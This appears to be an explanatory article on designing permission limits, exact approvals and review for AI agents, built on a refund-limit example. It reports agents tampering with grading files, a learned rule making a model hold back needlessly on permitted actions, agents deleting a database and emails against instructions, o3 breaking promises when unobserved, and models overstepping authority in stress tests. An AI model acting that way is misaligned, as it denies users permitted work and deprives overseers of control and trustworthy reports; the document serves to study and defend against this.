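| Result | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Mistral made a forbidden change | 27% | 0% |
| Runs in which Qwen made a forbidden change | 31% | 0% |
| Correct solutions by Qwen on a task within its ability | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
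| Correct solutions on the task that most tempted each model to tamper | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Both models tried to edit the grading file in all 12 runs of that most tempting task, but none of their edits produced a passing result. The gate stopped the tampering but did not help the models solve a problem beyond their ability.

The zeros follow from the design, because the gate always blocks a forbidden effect that it detects. A better measure is how often it fails to detect one. In 32 deliberate attempts to produce forbidden effects, a list of banned names let 75% through, while the strongest gate, which also monitored which files a program opened, let none through. Those attempts covered only a limited set of file operations. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic gate can be reliable for every possible program, because the general problem is undecidable.

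They also tested whether agents could learn restraint from earlier refusals. In a separate set of decisions, a rule that Mistral drew from earlier refusals cut its forbidden proposals in new situations from 34% to zero. But a version with the reasons shuffled worked just as well, so Mistral had apparently learned general caution rather than the operator's rule. In another test, the learned rule made Mistral hold back needlessly on 26% of permitted actions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash neither proposed forbidden actions nor held back needlessly in that test, even without a learned rule. This is encouraging for stronger models, but the test was easy for them and doesn't show how they behave under more pressure.

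### An approval for one exact action

With a standing limit of $500, A still needs a way to approve the occasional $900 refund. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* recommends that an approval cover one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. The employee would approve a $900 refund to this shipper for this load, which has had no refund so far. An instruction to keep the shipper happy would not count as an approval.

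In the lecture's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before acting, the software checks again that nothing relevant has changed. If another employee has already refunded the shipper, the software stops and prepares a new request. The assistant may remember the approval indefinitely, since the memory can't authorise another payment.

Instructions in plain words offer much weaker protection. The lecture describes an incident in July 2025 in which an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased a company's live database even though the user had repeatedly told it to freeze all changes. The agent still had a working password for the database. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent's software condensed the conversation and dropped the instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that its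 owner had only asked it to review.

Ding and colleagues have a rule that a record's scope may never silently widen, and a similar one for permissions, which may narrow over time but may not silently widen again. A system that followed these rules would have rejected the merged note about $900 refunds. Ding and colleagues looked for six properties of stored records in 435 works, and authority was the least studied, appearing in only 72.

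Old approvals also need to lapse when limits tighten. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's limit. The software numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can reject an order approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force.

Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network-security company Cloudflare, that people who must approve every step grow tired and click without reading. A should therefore require exact approvals only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as refunds above $500 and changes to bank details, and let the assistant look up delivery times without asking.

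### What a fixed limit misses

A gate can block only the effects on its list. Suppose A limits refunds but forgets to limit promises. The assistant could email a shipper that A will refund $900, and A might then have to pay or lose the customer, although the assistant never made a payment. A could add written promises to the list, but recognising a promise in an email is much harder than reading an amount on a payment form. Shajari argues that writing a requirement into a policy doesn't protect anyone if the software can't reliably observe or enforce it, and that this is the case for many social and ethical requirements.

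A more skilled assistant can also do more harm with the same permissions. If it handles 10 refunds a day at up to $500 each, it can wrongly pay out at most $5,000 a day. If it learns to handle 100, that maximum rises to $50,000, even though A hasn't changed its permissions. Capping the daily total would fix this. But an assistant that is allowed to negotiate may become much better at pressuring a desperate shipper, and A can't easily set a numerical limit on that.

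Keeping P fixed therefore isn't always enough, and A may need to shrink it when the assistant's abilities grow. Shajari proposes that authority should not automatically survive a significant change in the agent. Zhang and Zhang similarly suggest that each grant of authority list the changes it can survive. A might let its grant continue when the assistant learns a shipper's new address, but suspend it when the provider installs a different model or adds a payment tool. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often such a rule would interrupt useful work, and Shajari tested only a simulated trading system.

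### Permissions that grow with reliability

Many people would expect good work to earn more trust. A new employee at A might start with a $200 refund limit and have a $1,000 limit two years later. If A's staff approve every refund the assistant recommends, asking them each time wastes their attention and may make them careless about the cases that matter. Zhang and Zhang cite guidance from Amazon Web Services and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, as examples of frameworks that give an agent more autonomy after it performs well.

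A good record is evidence that the assistant is reliable. If independent reviewers check a fair sample of 300 of its recommended refunds between $500 and $900 and find no mistakes, A can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That may well be lower than the error rate of A's own staff.

However, the sample describes the past. In *Governable Individuals* (2026), an essay on the same design, Qin and colleagues argue that good conduct is evidence about what a system has done, whereas authorisation is a claim about what it may do in future. Shippers may behave differently once they discover that the assistant pays $900 without asking anyone, and the assistant may behave differently once nobody is checking. The experiments with OpenAI's o3 showed that a model can keep a promise when it expects a reward for honesty and break it when it doesn't.

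Skill at a task is also poor evidence that a system respects limits. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email could use the contact record it already had or search a manager's mailbox for more detail. No attacker told the agents to take the shortcut.

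| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that exceeded the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most often, usually by collecting more data than they needed. The weakest model's low rate of overstepping doesn't show restraint, because the model completed few tasks even when it stayed within its limits. For 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most tasks didn't require it.

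Cao and colleagues call this a stress test, and it doesn't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. They kept only tasks on which trial models took the shortcut in at least two of eight runs. A manual check of 20 tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them. Still, an operator who widened permissions based only on task completion would have given the widest permissions to models that often exceeded the ones they had.

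Zhang and Zhang offer a compromise that uses two limits. The operator fixes a ceiling B when it grants the authority, and the system's active permissions can move beneath it:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B.

A could set a ceiling of $900 and an active limit of $500 and specify what evidence would raise the active limit. If the assistant proposed $1,200, the formula would still allow no more than $900. The active limit could fall at any time, but no record of success could raise the ceiling.

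This follows the rule that only the operator may enlarge P, because A has explicitly agreed in advance to everything up to $900. But the evidence must come from someone other than the assistant. If the assistant can produce the evidence itself, for example by choosing which refunds count towards its record, A should assume that the assistant could reach $900 on the first day. Without an independent check, A shouldn't set a ceiling higher than it would be willing to grant immediately.

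In Silverlock's version, a person decides on each increase in permissions. The software records what agents do and looks for unused permissions and for refusals that repeatedly block useful work. It sends a proposal, with the evidence, to the person responsible for the policy. An approved change applies only to future tasks. During a task, permissions can only shrink; for example, the software might remove an agent's access to outside addresses after the agent reads protected data.

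Silverlock also warns against inferring too much from the records. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may be essential in a rare emergency.

Openly reviewed growth meets the main demands of both sides when mistakes are small and reversible. A's assistant could earn a higher refund limit, but a named person would decide whether to grant it. The proposal should include the refunds staff rejected as well as those they approved, and the new limit should expire unless A renews it. People who want automatic growth would still object to the delay. Their objection is reasonable for a $50 increase, which A could allow in advance under a ceiling. It is much weaker for a power such as changing bank details, where one mistake could cost more than years of approvals.

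Review can also become a formality. If A's manager receives 30 proposals a month and accepts them all in a minute, A has a record of explicit decisions that involved little judgement. Sending fewer proposals, each with an estimate of the most A could lose, would give the manager a better chance of refusing the bad ones.

### Telling customers about changes

A can review changes only if it knows about them. Microsoft's design guidelines recommend personalising an AI system by learning from what a user does over time, limiting disruptive changes when the system adapts, and telling the user when it gains or updates capabilities. This advice is sensible for changes inside P. If the assistant learns to put the fuel surcharge on a separate line, it could start with a few quotes and let A's staff object before it changes the rest.

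Telling A about a change doesn't count as getting A's permission. If A receives a message that "your assistant can now issue refunds of up to $900" and doesn't reply, A still hasn't approved the increase. The UT Austin lecture has a similar rule that software must never treat an unavailable operator as having agreed.

The provider should therefore separate new abilities and changed habits from requests for more authority:

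| Change | What the provider could tell A | What happens if A doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| A new ability | The assistant can now read scanned delivery receipts | It uses the ability only on documents it may already open |
| A changed habit | It now suggests a partial refund before the shipper asks, if a load is more than four hours late | The habit continues within the $500 limit, and A can reverse it at any time |
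| A request for authority | It has evidence for raising the refund limit to $700 | The limit stays at $500 |

The same rule should cover changes the provider makes. Qin and colleagues would require the operator's signature before a supplier could replace the model behind an agent, even if the product kept its name. That may be excessive for minor updates, and a provider that releases several versions a day couldn't wait for each customer to sign. A could instead agree in advance to updates that pass its own tests and add no new tools. A new payment tool would stay off until A turned it on.
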